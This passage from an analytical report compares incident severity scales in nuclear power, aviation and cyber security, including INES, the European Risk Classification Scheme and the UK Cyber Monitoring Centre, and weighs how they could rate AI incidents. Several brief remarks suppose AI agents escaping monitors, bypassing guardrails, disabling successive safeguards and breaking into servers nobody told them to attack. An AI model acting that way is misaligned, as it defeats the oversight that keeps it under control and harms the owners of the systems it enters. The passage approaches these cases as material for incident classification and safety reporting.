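A defence-in-depth rating cannot exceed Level 3, because the event made an accident more likely but did not cause one. The cap is lower for less dangerous activities. It is Level 2 if the worst possible accident would be rated Level 3 or 4, and Level 1 if it would be rated lower. These caps determine how potential harm ranks against actual harm, which the OECD's definitions of AI incidents leave open. Under INES, a near miss can rank above minor harm but never above an accident. The drawback is that a reactor one failure away from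 a meltdown gets the same Level 3 rating as a worker's burned hand.

### Chernobyl and Fukushima

Chernobyl is easy to rate. The manual's example of such an accident includes 1.8 million TBq of iodine-131, 85,000 of caesium and 10,000 of strontium-90. The calculation is:

1,800,000 + (40 × 85,000) + (20 × 10,000) = 5,400,000 TBq

This is more than 100 times the threshold for Level 7, so raters did not need to add the other substances or apply the other tests. They also rated the accident in hindsight, since INES did not exist until four years later.

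Japan's Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA) had to rate the Fukushima accident while it was happening. In the days after a tsunami flooded Fukushima Daiichi on 11 March 2011, Japan issued eight separate ratings for events there and at the neighbouring Fukushima Daini plant (World Nuclear News, *Fukushima moved to Level 7*, 2011). By 18 March, NISA had provisionally rated the accidents at Daiichi's reactors 1, 2 and 3 as Level 5 each.

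On 12 April, NISA replaced these three ratings with a single provisional Level 7. Reactor 4 stayed at Level 3, according to NucNet's *Fukushima Daiichi INES Rating Increased to Level 7*. Kyodo News' *Japan ups Fukushima nuke crisis severity to 7, same as Chernobyl* (2011) reported that NISA and Japan's Nuclear Safety Commission had estimated the release at between 370,000 and 630,000 TBq. Even a third of the lower figure is more than twice the threshold for Level 7, so the size of the release justified the new rating whether or not NISA treated the three reactors as one event.

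Provisional ratings were normal practice. *INES Ratings on the Events in Fukushima Dai-ichi NPS* (2011), which states the first ratings, explains that NISA begins with a temporary rating whenever an event occurs. The IAEA manual also recommends a provisional rating when the facts are incomplete, followed by a final rating and an explanation of any difference between the two.

But a rule in the manual makes early ratings likely to be too low. If a large release is possible but has not yet happened, the provisional rating will usually reflect only what has happened so far. This keeps speculation out of the rating, but it also gives the public little warning when a crisis is getting worse. Japan's tsunami forecasters now take the opposite approach and assume the worst. The manual says explicitly that nobody should use INES to decide on an emergency response.

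### A near miss at Forsmark

On 25 July 2006, an electrical fault disconnected a reactor at Forsmark in Sweden from the grid. The voltage inside the plant rose to about 120 per cent of normal, which tripped two of the four devices that supply uninterrupted power. Without them, two of the four emergency diesel generators could not connect, and the control room lost many of its instrument readings. The reactor shut down as designed, and staff restored the missing power by hand after about 20 minutes. The manual includes a lightly modified version of this event as a worked example.

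There was no release, no excessive dose and no damage to the fuel, so only the defence-in-depth test could produce a rating above 0. A loss of grid power is an expected initiator, and in this case it actually occurred. The plant's rules allowed it to run for a limited time with two of the four systems out of action. These facts lead to the cell marked "1 or 2" in the table. The raters chose 1 because all the cooling systems were available once staff had switched the power supply by hand.

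They then added a level for common cause. The high voltage had reached all four power devices and could easily have disabled them all, so the plant had less protection than the number of devices suggested. The event report, reproduced by the Laka Foundation, gives the same reason for raising the rating from 1 to 2.

Not everyone accepted that this was a minor event. In DW's *Swedish Nuclear Scare Reignites German Atomic Questions*, a critic named Höglund said it was "sheer luck" that the event had not become a catastrophe worse than Chernobyl. The plant's operator, Vattenfall, replied that the two working generators were enough to run the cooling system, and Sweden's environment ministry said the reactor had never come close to a meltdown. INES cannot completely settle this argument, but it identifies the questions in dispute, which are how much protection remained and whether the same fault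 could have removed the rest.

By comparison, the manual describes a fire at another plant that cut off all electrical power. Staff kept the reactor cool by pumping in water with diesel fire pumps, which were not part of the safety systems. The manual rates this event Level 3 because any of several further failures could have caused an accident.

### Countries rate themselves

The country where an event happens normally rates it, and the IAEA does not rate events itself. Each of the more than 60 participating countries has a national officer who posts its ratings to a shared system. The IAEA manual encourages countries to report events of Level 2 and above, or of international public interest, within 24 hours if possible.

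Participation in INES is voluntary. A 1986 convention requires countries to give early notice of accidents that could spread radiation across borders, but it does not require them to use INES. The manual gives no outside body the power to overrule a rating. When Fukushima went to Level 7, IAEA (2011) confirmed only that NISA had "submitted" the new rating.

National officers can read and question the reasoning behind each other's ratings, but the public cannot see the form that records it. This scrutiny gives countries some reason to rate carefully, but it offers little protection against a country that wants to understate an accident. Japan's nuclear regulator, NISA, was part of the industry ministry, yet it eventually gave the Fukushima accident the highest rating without being forced to by anyone outside Japan.

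Voluntary rating also leaves large gaps. Spencer Wheatley, Benjamin Sovacool and Didier Sornette compiled 174 nuclear incidents and accidents for *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings*, but could find INES ratings for only 72. They found ratings for 74 per cent of the events in Western Europe, but only 26 per cent in Asia and 20 per cent in North America. Some gaps are unsurprising because many of the events happened before INES was introduced in 1990. But such uneven coverage makes the ratings a poor basis for comparing regions.

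### Smythe's alternative

After Fukushima, the geophysicist Smythe (2011) criticized INES in *An objective nuclear accident magnitude scale*. Smythe argued that the scale sorts accidents into a few coarse classes with nothing above 7, that it is a public relations tool from an agency whose statute commits it to promoting nuclear power, and that it confuses magnitude with intensity, which seismologists keep apart.

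Because INES stops at Level 7, Chernobyl and Fukushima have the same rating. If the tenfold steps continued, Level 8 would start at 500,000 TBq and Level 9 at 5 million TBq. Chernobyl would be a 9, and Fukushima would have been a 7 or an 8, depending on which of the April 2011 estimates was right. The Japanese government had to correct the impression that the accidents were comparable. METI's *INES (the International Nuclear and Radiological Event Scale) Rating on the Events* (2011) gave the rating and immediately added that Fukushima had released only about 10 per cent as much radioactive material as Chernobyl.

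Smythe proposed a Nuclear Accident Magnitude Scale (NAMS) with no upper limit:

M = log₁₀(20R)

R is the amount of radioactive material that escapes from the site into the air, in terabecquerels of iodine-131 equivalent. The factor of 20 matches the magnitudes to INES levels, so that a release of 500 TBq, the top of Level 4, has a magnitude of exactly 4.0. Each additional unit of magnitude represents a release ten times as large. Smythe calculated magnitudes of 8.0 for Chernobyl and 7.5 for Fukushima, using a later and higher estimate of the Fukushima release than the government's April figure.

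The formula removes judgement from the calculation, but someone still has to estimate the release. Three Mile Island comes out at 7.9, almost equal to Chernobyl. Smythe's *Appendix* (2011) explains that this uses ten times the official estimate of the release, because Smythe believes the official one is far too low. The release described in the IAEA manual is far below Level 4 and would give a magnitude of less than 3. Part of the disagreement may come from noble gases. Smythe follows INES in leaving them out when rating a 1999 accident at Tokaimura in Japan, but doesn't mention doing so for Three Mile Island.

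Kyshtym has a similar problem. Smythe uses a release of a million terabecquerels (TBq), which gives a magnitude of 7.3. The manual's example of an exploding waste tank closely resembles Kyshtym, but its release is 20,500 TBq after conversion to iodine-131 equivalent, which gives a magnitude of 5.6.

These differences also weaken the evidence for nuclear "dragon-kings", because Wheatley and colleagues based their test on Smythe's magnitudes. Two of the four outliers were Three Mile Island and Kyshtym. With the manual's figures, only Chernobyl and Fukushima would still be clear outliers.

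NAMS also cannot rate a near miss such as Forsmark, where R was zero, because the logarithm of zero is undefined. The core melt at Three Mile Island would have had no magnitude if the containment had held perfectly. A magnitude based only on what escaped would likewise give no rating to an incident in which an AI agent defeated most of its safeguards and was stopped by the last one.

### How well INES matches the damage

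Wheatley and colleagues compared INES levels with the financial cost of accidents, valuing each death at $6 million. They found that cost rose by a factor of only about 2.7 with each level, rather than ten. They could not distinguish Level 3 from Level 4 events by cost. Fukushima would have needed a rating of 10.6 to fit the general pattern.

INES does not claim to measure cost, but comparing costs shows how much two accidents with the same rating can differ. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated 7, the top of the scale. Chernobyl released several times more radioactive material, but by one set of estimates Fukushima cost about five times as much, $166 billion against $32 billion. If the scale had more levels above 7, Chernobyl would rank higher on releases and Fukushima on cost.

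They also compared INES with NAMS and found that a one-level rise in INES went with a rise of about 1.7 in NAMS magnitude. They concluded that the INES levels for the largest releases were too low. This result depends partly on Smythe's disputed figures, but the ceiling at level 7 would bias the comparison in the same direction even without them.

Ratings depend on judgement even when everyone agrees on the facts. Several cells in the defence-in-depth table offer a choice of two levels, and a finding of poor safety culture can raise the rating by another level. The IAEA manual does not always follow its own guidance. It recommends Level 2 when the protection against a common initiator was only just enough, but one analysis in its Forsmark example gives Level 1 for a complete grid failure, against which the protection would have been just enough. The final rating was still Level 2 because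 the other analysis gave a higher result.

### The case for a communication tool

Most of these are objections to INES as a scientific measurement. The IAEA presents it as a way to tell the public roughly how serious an event was, and warns against using it to compare the safety of countries or companies. An article in the IAEA Bulletin (2008) argued that few people could grasp the severity of an earthquake without its magnitude, and that nuclear events need a number for the same reason. It also admitted that INES was still fairly obscure.

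For this purpose, coarse levels have the advantage of being less likely to change when estimates are revised. Estimates of the Fukushima release rose from 370,000 TBq in April 2011 to about 1.6 million TBq that October. The NAMS magnitude would have risen from 6.9 to 7.5, while the INES level would have stayed at 7. A scale with decimals would have distinguished Fukushima from Chernobyl, but it would also have encouraged people to treat every revision as meaningful.

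A single worldwide number for releases would also not describe the events that regulators deal with most often. France alone has more than a hundred Level 1 events a year, according to its nuclear regulator, ASN. INES gives officials a standard way to report a closed valve or a failed generator without hiding it or causing alarm, and people who have seen many Level 1 reports have some idea of what Level 5 means.

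## Aviation: rating how close an event came to an accident

European aviation authorities rate an event by the accident it could have become and the safeguards that remained to prevent it, whether or not anyone was harmed. A near miss can therefore rank above an accident, which is impossible under INES.

### Accidents, serious incidents and incidents

The basic classes come from Annex 13 to the Convention on International Civil Aviation, which sets the international rules for investigating air accidents. *Serious incident classification* (Godley, 2020) gives the definitions. In an accident, someone dies or is seriously injured, the aircraft sustains damage or structural failure, or the aircraft goes missing. An incident is any other event that affects or could affect safety. A serious incident is one whose circumstances indicate "a high probability of an accident". According to a note in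 the annex, the difference between an accident and a serious incident "lies only in the result".

An event's class determines who investigates it. Annex 13 requires countries to investigate accidents, and serious incidents involving aircraft that weigh more than 2,250 kilograms. It does not require them to investigate ordinary incidents. Large airlines have so few accidents that investigators who studied only accidents would miss many chances to prevent the next one.

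For years, countries had only a list of examples to help them recognise a serious incident. Some treated it as a checklist and refused to investigate anything that was not on it. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the UN agency responsible for the annex, noticed that countries were investigating fewer serious incidents than it expected. In July 2020 it added a test with two questions, which the Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *Classifying Serious Incidents Based on Attachment C of Annex 13* (2022) explains:

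1. Is there a credible way in which the incident could have become an accident?
2. Were the remaining defences effective, so that several would have had to fail together, or limited, so that few or none were left?

An event is a serious incident only if it could credibly have become an accident and the remaining defences against that accident were limited. Investigators ignore any defence that had already failed. If only luck prevented the accident, the defences count as limited.

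For example, an engine failure in a single-engine light aircraft usually leads to a forced landing, which is a credible accident. The failure is a serious incident over a city or mountains, where the pilot has little left to rely on, but an ordinary incident over an airfield. If one engine of a twin-engine jet fails in cruise, no accident is credible because the crew can divert on the other engine.

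Without the word "credible", every incident would count as a potential catastrophe, as the Australian Transport Safety Bureau points out. People rating AI incidents would have the same problem, because they can nearly always imagine a chain of events that leads from a misbehaving agent to a disaster.

ICAO adapted its test from Event Risk Classification, a method that the ARMS Working Group developed between 2007 and 2010 and introduced in *The ARMS Methodology for Operational Risk Assessment in Aviation Organisations*. Airlines answer two similar questions to place an event in a four-by-four matrix, which gives it a value from 1 to 2,500. According to ICAO's *Aviation Risk Management Solutions (ARMS) and Event Risk Classification (ERC)* (2024), the main advantage is that raters don't have to guess how likely the event was, because it has already happened. Raters still have to judge how good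 the remaining barriers were.

### The European Risk Classification Scheme

*Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2020/2034* (2020) turned this approach into a detailed legal procedure, the European Risk Classification Scheme (ERCS). Each rating is a letter and a digit.

The letter stands for the worst accident that was likely to follow. Raters choose one of ten accident types, such as a mid-air collision or a fire, and then estimate how many people could have died.

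| Letter | Worst likely accident |
|---|---|
| X | More than 100 possible deaths |
| S | 20 to 100 possible deaths |
| M | 2 to 19 possible deaths |
| I | One possible death |
| E | Injuries or minor damage only |
| A | No likelihood of an accident |

The digit shows how much protection was left. The regulation lists eight barriers in the order they would normally stop an accident and gives each a weight.

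| Barrier | Weight |
|---|---|
| 1. Design and maintenance of aircraft, equipment and infrastructure | 5 |
| 2. Planning before the flight | 2 |
| 3. Regulations and procedures | 3 |
| 4. People noticing the danger and acting on it | 2 |
| 5. Warning systems | 3 |
| 6. Late recovery | 1 |
| 7. Protections that limit or prevent the outcome, including luck | 1 |
| 8. Low energy of the event (for some types of accident only) | 1 |

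Raters identify the barrier that stopped the event. They add its weight to the weights of all later barriers that they know or assume were still in place. Earlier barriers do not count because the event had already got past them. A total of 1 or 2 gives the digit 1, a total of 3 or 4 gives 2, and so on up to 9. The digit 0 means no barrier held and the accident happened.

Suppose that a small plane taxis onto a runway by mistake while an airliner with 150 people on board is about to land. The worst likely accident is a collision on the runway with more than 100 deaths, so the letter is X. The digit depends on what prevented the collision. The table works through four versions of the event, assuming that barriers 6 and 7 were always available. (Barrier 8 does not apply to runway collisions.)

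| What prevented the collision | Weights | Rating | Colour | Numerical value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The airliner's crew pulled up at the last moment | 1 + 1 = 2 | X1 | Red | 100,000 |
| The controller noticed, at an airport with no warning system | 2 + 1 + 1 = 4 | X2 | Red | 10,000 |
| A warning system alerted the controller | 3 + 1 + 1 = 5 | X3 | Yellow | 1,000 |
| The controller noticed, with a working warning system in reserve | 2 + 3 + 1 + 1 = 7 | X4 | Yellow | 100 |

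Red means high risk, yellow means elevated risk, and green means low risk. The controller does the same thing in the second and fourth versions, but the event at the airport without a warning system gets a value 100 times as high, because there was less to prevent a moment's inattention from causing a collision.

One judgment can change the rating. In the third version, the raters decide that nothing would have softened or prevented the collision once late recovery had failed, so barrier 7 no longer counts. The total falls from 5 to 4, and the event goes from yellow X3 to red X2.

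A near miss can score higher on the ERCS than an accident. *A New Way to Measure* (Werfelman, 2018) cites an example from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) in which a ground vehicle hits an aircraft and causes substantial damage. Under Annex 13, this is an accident, while a very close miss between two aircraft in flight is only a serious incident, although it carried more risk. On the ERCS, the vehicle collision would probably be rated I0, with a value of 10,000. A close miss rated X1 has ten times that value, the same as an actual crash in which 2 to 19 people could have died.

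Authorities can also add the values. EASA (2024) totals them for each type of accident to decide which types deserve priority. Authorities could not do this with INES levels, which only rank events. Adding ERCS values makes sense only if each step in the digit makes an accident about ten times less likely. The regulation does not give data to support that figure or explain how its drafters chose the weights.

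According to EASA's *Effective Aviation Safety Occurrence Reporting Systems*, each report a company submits must include a risk classification, which the national authority reviews, amends if necessary and endorses. Only the authorities have to use the ERCS, according to Pelchen-Medwed's *European Risk Classification Sheme* (2023). Investigators can also use the ERCS to search a large number of reports for serious incidents they might otherwise overlook.

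### Runway incursion categories

A simpler scheme covers runway incursions, in which an aircraft, vehicle or person is on a runway by mistake. *Runway Incursions*, from the US aviation regulator, the FAA, describes its four categories.

| Category | Meaning |
|---|---|
| A | A collision was narrowly avoided |
| B | There was a significant potential for collision, and people may have had to react very quickly |
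| C | There was ample time or distance to avoid a collision |
| D | The incursion had no immediate safety consequences |

Raters consider how close the aircraft or vehicles came, how fast they were moving, how much time people had to react, whether anyone took evasive action, and conditions such as the weather. They don't have to count barriers or imagine an accident in any detail. ICAO's version has a fifth category, E. AAIA, Hong Kong's air accident investigation authority, notes that Annex 13's examples of possible serious incidents include category A incursions.

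The drawback is that distance depends partly on luck. Two pilots can make the same wrong turn onto a runway, one when it is empty and the other when a jet is about to land. The first incursion is probably a D and the second could be an A. *Strengthening air traffic safety management by moving from outcome-based towards risk-based evaluation* (Stroeve, Som and colleagues, 2016) therefore proposed rating the risk of the whole scenario instead of its outcome. Otherwise, safety managers may overreact to the As and learn too little from the Ds.

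### Do different raters reach the same rating?

*Do experts agree when assessing risks?* (Karanikas and Kaspers, 2016) describes two studies at a large European airline that cast doubt on how reliably experts assess risk. In one, ten accident investigators assessed 12 real events, and their agreement on the worst possible outcome, the most credible outcome and the level of risk was low to moderate. In the other, only four of 14 experienced pilots gave judgements consistent enough for the researchers to rely on them as experts.

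These studies came before the ERCS, whose fixed list of barriers may help raters agree. But raters still have to decide which accident was likely to follow, which is one of the things the investigators disagreed about.

Raters seem to be more reliable at classifying the causes of accidents than at judging how close an event came to one. In *Assessment of the Human Factors Analysis and Classification System (HFACS)*, Ergai, Cohen and colleagues (2016) recruited 125 safety professionals to test a system for classifying the human causes of accidents. They found it reliable, both between raters and when the same person repeated the task, although training made a difference. I suspect this is partly because raters have evidence of causes but none of an accident that never happened.

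Aviation authorities use set procedures to limit disagreement over ratings. For runway incursions, ICAO's *RIAT Guidance* describes a panel on which the air traffic, flight standards and airport organisations each have one vote. The panel tries to reach consensus but doesn't have to, and it can postpone a rating until it has more data. An incursion that involves only one aircraft, vehicle or pedestrian is rated D by default. SKYbrary's *Runway Incursion Severity Risk Calculator* (2022) describes a free calculator that ICAO commissioned so that different countries would rate the same event the same way.

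### Why pilots report near misses

These schemes would be of little use if people didn't report near misses. A crash is hard to hide, but a pilot who crosses a runway without permission may be the only person who knows about it, and reporting the mistake could lead to a fine or a harsher penalty.

*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) examines incident reporting in nine safety-critical industries in the United States: nuclear power, aviation, pesticides, pharmaceuticals, cybersecurity, dams, rail, workplace safety and healthcare. Near misses matter because there are so many of them. The paper cites one healthcare estimate that they are up to 300 times as common as events that do harm.

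The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) has been described as the gold standard for voluntary reporting. The FAA can punish pilots, so it handed the system to NASA, which cannot. NASA removes the names from reports, and the FAA has agreed not to use them for enforcement, with certain exceptions. The system has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had picked up. ASRS is one of many channels, and the FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups, such as flight attendants, technicians and air traffic controllers.

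Investigation is separate from regulation too. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates accidents but has no regulatory power. Wei and Heim argue that this independence has made companies and outside experts more willing to take part.

Few industries try to learn from incidents and punish people for them in the same system, because the two goals conflict. Usually, the law requires companies to report serious harm, and a separate voluntary channel collects near misses without punishing anyone.

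Copying ASRS does not guarantee success. The US railway regulator set up a similar system, also run by NASA, but only 23 of about 800 railway companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that such a system would suit AI. AI developers compete fiercely and have been reluctant to share technical details. Some of the FAA's other programmes depend on labour unions, which hardly exist in the AI industry. Harm from a general-purpose model can also appear in any sector, so the people who know about it may have no connection with the developer.

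### What carries over to AI

The most useful idea for AI is to rate an event by the safeguards that remained. This works even when nobody has been hurt, and it distinguishes an agent stopped by the first safeguard from one that reached the last. Investigators could apply it to the Hugging Face break-in. INES also has a test for remaining safeguards, but the ERCS weights them by strength and does not cap the rating of near misses.

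The weights are the hardest part to copy. Aviation analysts can draw on decades of accident investigations and millions of reports when they judge that a warning system should count for more than a last-second recovery. AI companies have no comparable record of how often a monitor catches an escaping agent, and each new model would make such a record less reliable. ICAO warns that Event Risk Classification was not intended for other industries, and that even air traffic control organisations need their own barrier model before they can use it.

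The letter would also be difficult to assign. An airliner has a known number of seats, and accident investigators know the main ways it can crash. Nobody has a similar list of the ways an AI agent can cause harm, so raters could disagree by several letters about the worst likely result of the same escape.

Aviation's barriers also stand in a fixed order, and its hazards do not adapt to get around them. AI agents have already bypassed guardrails, and an agent that gets past one safeguard may use that access to disable the next. Even in aviation, ICAO's *Overview of SRM methods and analysis based on systems thinking* (2026) cautions that studying the parts of a complex system separately may not predict how the whole will behave. An AI company could avoid the problem of weighting barriers by counting those that remained, but then a monitor that catches nearly every escape would count the same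 as one that catches half.

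## Cyber attacks: rating by national consequence and by cost

Cyber attacks are the closest model for AI incidents because attackers adapt to get round safeguards, unlike the hazards in aviation. The US government rates these attacks by their likely effect on the country, while an independent British organisation rates them by cost, once it has an estimate.

### The US Cyber Incident Severity Schema

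The US government introduced its six-level Cyber Incident Severity Schema in 2016, alongside PPD-41, a presidential directive on how federal agencies should respond to cyber incidents. The descriptions of the upper levels below follow the wording of CISA's *Federal Incident Notification Guidelines* (2023).

| Level | Name | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | Emergency (black) | An imminent threat to wide-scale critical infrastructure services, the stability of the national government or the lives of US persons |
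| 4 | Severe (red) | Likely to have a significant impact on public health or safety, national security, economic security, foreign relations or civil liberties |
| 3 | High (orange) | Likely to have a demonstrable impact on any of these or on public confidence |
| 2 | Medium (yellow) | May have an impact on them |
| 1 | Low (green) | Unlikely to have an impact on them |
| 0 | Baseline (white) | Unsubstantiated or inconsequential |

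Level 3 is the main threshold. Incidents at or above it count as "significant" under the directive, and agencies can form a joint group to coordinate their response. The Justice Department, mainly through the FBI, pursues the attackers, the Department of Homeland Security helps the victims, and the intelligence agencies supply information. The schema gives agencies a shared view of how urgent an incident is and how senior the officials in charge should be, but it doesn't prescribe a separate response for each level.

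An attack can receive a high severity rating before it has done any damage, because the definitions refer to what is likely to happen. Raters consider whether the attackers are still preparing, have gained a foothold or have caused an effect, and what they seem to want.

Suppose investigators find an intruder in the control system of a power grid, but the power is still on. The incident could be a Level 5 if they believe the intruder is about to cut the power, or might be a Level 2 if they think the intruder is only gathering information. Agencies can make this judgement within hours, but two teams with the same evidence could rate the incident three levels apart.

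The levels also mix probability with severity. From Level 1 to Level 3, an impact mostly becomes more likely, while Level 4 differs from Level 3 in that the impact would be larger. This makes it unclear how to rate an attack with a one-in-five chance of blacking out a city. The attack "may" have an impact, which suggests Level 2, but a blackout would be far worse than the impacts Level 2 seems meant to cover.

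*Categorizing and Assessing the Severity of Disruptive Cyber Events* (2019), a policy brief from CISSM, a research centre at the University of Maryland, called the directive an important step towards clarifying when the federal government should get involved. But it argued that the directive provided no standard method for ranking incidents on the scale and drew no important distinctions between types of incident.

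Intent would be harder to judge in AI incidents. Investigators can often infer what a criminal gang or a foreign intelligence service wants from its past behaviour. But when an AI agent breaks into a server that nobody told it to attack, there may be no person whose intentions determine the severity level, and researchers disagree about to what extent AI agents have intentions of their own.

Other governments have nevertheless copied the schema or matched their own scales to it. Cyber Policy Portal, a database of national cyber policies, reproduces another country's scale with the equivalent US level beside each of that country's levels. IST's warning levels for loss of control over AI, in *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), use the same range as the US schema.

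### Arithmetic on ranked labels

CISA now has a more standardised method, the National Cyber Incident Scoring System. Staff answer a set of questions about an incident, and each answer has a score. As Cyber Policy Portal explains, staff multiply each score by its question's weight and add the results to get a weighted average between 0 and 100. That number determines the incident's priority.

Averaging the answers into a score makes ratings more consistent, since two people who give the same answers get the same score. But a low score on one question can offset a high score on another. INES avoids this by taking the highest result from its separate tests. Averaging also requires the gaps between answers to have a definite size, but the answers may give only a ranking.

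The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) shows what can go wrong. Security teams use it to rate flaws in software, not incidents, from 0 to 10. An analyst chooses a label for each of several properties, such as whether an attacker needs a password. Three of the labels describe the possible damage: to confidentiality (C), if the attacker can read data; to integrity (I), if the attacker can change it; and to availability (A), if the attacker can shut the system down. In version 3.1, "none" counts as 0, "low" as 0.22 and "high" as 0.56. For a flaw whose effects stay within one component, the formula is:

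Impact = 6.42 × [1 − (1 − C)(1 − I)(1 − A)]

The final score is the impact score plus a score for how easy the flaw is to exploit, rounded up to one decimal place and capped at 10. A flaw that anyone on the internet can easily exploit, without a password or any help from the victim, gets 3.89 for ease of exploitation.

Two flaws may be equally easy to exploit but differ in the damage they allow. The first lets an attacker read everything on the system but do nothing else. Its impact is 6.42 × 0.56 = 3.60, which gives a score of 7.5. The second allows limited damage of all three kinds. Its impact is 6.42 × (1 − 0.78³) = 3.37, which gives 7.3. By these scores, the first flaw seems slightly worse.

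If "low" had been worth 0.25 instead of 0.22, the second flaw would have scored 7.6 and ranked above the first. The labels only place "low" between "none" and "high", so they give no basis for choosing one value over the other. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute made this objection in 2018, arguing that CVSS treats ranked categories as measurements and that its designers had not adequately justified the formula.

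In defence of CVSS, its designers tuned the numbers to match experts' opinions of real flaws, and a company with thousands of flaws needs some way to decide which to repair first. Both flaws in the example also fall in the "high" band, from 7.0 to 8.9, whichever value "low" has, so the band is more trustworthy than the decimal. Version 4.0, released in 2023, dropped the formula. Its designers sorted the possible combinations of labels into 270 groups and used experts' comparisons to rank them. The scores still have a decimal place, but they are now openly based on expert judgement.

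A formula for AI incidents that gave points for "high autonomy" and "low harm" would have the same weakness. People would probably also use its scores to compare companies, even though a small change in the points could reverse their ranking.

### The Cyber Monitoring Centre

Money doesn't have this problem, because a loss of £2 billion is twice a loss of £1 billion. The Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC), a British non-profit launched in February 2025, bases its ratings mainly on financial loss.

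*A Category Three Cyber Hurricane* (Leiserson, 2025) explains that the idea came from the insurance industry. Insurers were fairly confident about pricing everyday cyber crime, but not attacks that hit large parts of the economy at once. In January 2024, James Burns of the insurer CFC proposed a severity scale like those for hurricanes, so that a policy could exclude a Category 5 event instead of describing the exclusion in pages of legal language.

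The CMC assigns each event a category from 1 to 5, using a matrix of the financial loss to UK organisations and the share of them affected. The categories start at losses of £100 million, and Category 5 means more than £5 billion, according to SCL's *Cybersecurity Monitoring Centre*. Category 3 requires a loss of between £1 billion and £5 billion and a material effect on more than 2,700 organisations. An organisation counts as affected if it loses £1,000, and fines don't count towards the loss, according to IT Brew's *UK's CMC to rank cyber incident severity* (2025). A small supplier that loses a few thousand pounds therefore adds as much to the number affected as a car manufacturer that loses hundreds of millions.

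WiredGov's *Cyber Monitoring Centre Launched* lists four stages in the rating process of the Cyber Monitoring Centre (CMC): an initial review, data collection, modelling and categorisation. Staff use polling, technical data and published accounts, and Computer Weekly adds that they talk to victims, investigators, lawyers and people who handle insurance claims. A technical committee chaired by Ciaran Martin, the first head of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), then decides the category. The CMC publishes a free report with each rating and aims to finish within 30 days.

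### Marks and Spencer, the Co-op and Jaguar Land Rover

The CMC issued its first live rating on 20 June 2025, for attacks that April on the retailers Marks and Spencer and the Co-op. It treated the attacks as a single Category 2 event and estimated the loss at £270 million to £440 million. Infosecurity Magazine's *M&S and Co-op Hacks Classified as Single Cyber Event* reports that the estimate included lost sales at the retailers, their franchisees and their suppliers, legal costs, and the cost of restoring computer systems. A data company found that average daily spending at Marks and Spencer fell by 22 per cent during the event.

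The CMC combined the attacks because the same group seemed to have carried out both, using similar methods. It left out an attack on the department store Harrods from around the same time. Rating the combined attacks separately would have counted two events instead of one, and one might have been rated lower. Anyone rating AI incidents would face the same choice when one model causes incidents in several places.

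The attack on Jaguar Land Rover (JLR) was much more expensive. The company shut down its computer systems on 2 September 2025, and production at three British plants stopped for about five weeks. On 22 October, the Cyber Monitoring Centre (2025) rated the attack Category 3. It estimated the loss at £1.9 billion, with a range of £1.6 billion to £2.1 billion, and found that the attack had affected more than 5,000 organisations. It said the attack appeared to be the most economically damaging cyber event ever to hit the UK.

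Much of this figure was a forecast, because the CMC used information only up to 17 October, when the recovery had barely begun. The CMC calculated that each week without production cost JLR's British operations £108 million, or about £540 million over five weeks. It assumed that production would recover in a straight line between 8 October and early January. If production started from zero, the shortfall during that recovery would cost nearly £700 million more, before counting any later overtime to catch up.

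The CMC acknowledged other gaps. JLR had released few technical details, some of the evidence was anecdotal, and nobody outside the company knew whether the attackers had damaged factory equipment. The model also assumed that JLR would keep its key suppliers solvent and left out losses abroad.

The category was much more certain than the estimate, because the loss would have had to fall by almost half, or rise to more than two and a half times the estimate, to leave the Category 3 band. Economic statistics give a rough check on the estimate. Hinton (2026), in *Half Of This Year's Manufacturing Ransomware*, notes that the Bank of England named the attack as one of two reasons the economy grew by 0.2 per cent in the third quarter instead of the 0.3 per cent the Bank had forecast. Britain produces roughly £750 billion of goods and services a quarter, so the shortfall was about £750 million.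 This cannot confirm the £1.9 billion, because there was another cause and most of the recovery came after September, but it makes a loss on that scale plausible.

Both ratings took longer than the CMC's target. The JLR rating came 50 days after the shutdown, and the retail rating came at least 50 days after the April attacks. The CMC does not appear to have rated another event by mid-2026. Computer Weekly's *UK's largest businesses dangerously exposed to cloud outages* describes a study the CMC published in July 2026 of hypothetical failures at large cloud providers. A 24-hour outage in a major region could cause direct revenue losses of £650 million to £1 billion. The study also maps which companies depend on each provider, and this should help the CMC rate a real outage. A similar map of who relies on which AI models would be useful to have before a serious AI incident, since nobody could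 draw one up in the first few days.

### What a cost scale misses

A scale based on losses gives a very low rating to an attack that has not happened yet. Volt Typhoon, a Chinese state hacking group, has been gaining access to systems that it could disrupt later. "Volt Typhoon, if realised, is a Category 5," Martin told Computer Weekly in 2026. Until someone uses that access, the losses consist mostly of the cost of finding and removing the intruders. The US schema could give the same intrusion a high rating immediately if officials were convinced of the danger.

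Rating by cost can also understate harm that causes little financial loss. In 2024 an attack on Synnovis, a company that runs medical laboratories, delayed procedures and caused blood shortages. Computer Weekly reported that the CMC, in a trial of its scale, rated the attack Category 2 because the loss was below £1 billion and it affected less than 0.1 per cent of organisations. The JLR attack was rated one category higher, although it did not endanger lives in the same way. Raters can reduce this problem by considering other effects alongside cost, as the EU does in its thresholds for incidents at financial firms, but they then have to decide how much each effect matters.

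One clear advantage of a cost scale for AI is that it doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. In the same trial, the CMC gave Category 3 to the CrowdStrike failure of July 2024, which involved no attacker. A faulty update to security software had disabled Windows computers around the world. A rater could use the same method for damage by an AI agent without first settling whether the agent malfunctioned, misunderstood its instructions or was pursuing a goal of its own. But most of the episodes that AI companies were investigating in September 2026 would fall far below £100 million and get no category.

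Britain already has a faster scale for deciding how to respond. Since 2018, the National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has used six levels based on consequences such as loss of life or disruption to essential services, and each level indicates who should act. The NCSC and CMC scales are numbered in opposite directions. Category 1 is a national emergency for the NCSC but the mildest rating from the CMC, so a headline about a "Category 1 cyber attack" could mean either.

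## Scales for the harm AI incidents cause

A scale based on money gives little weight to harms such as a wrongful accusation or a leaked medical record. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker* instead rates each incident separately on 13 kinds of harm, from 1 (negligible) to 5 (catastrophic). A language model assigns the ratings.

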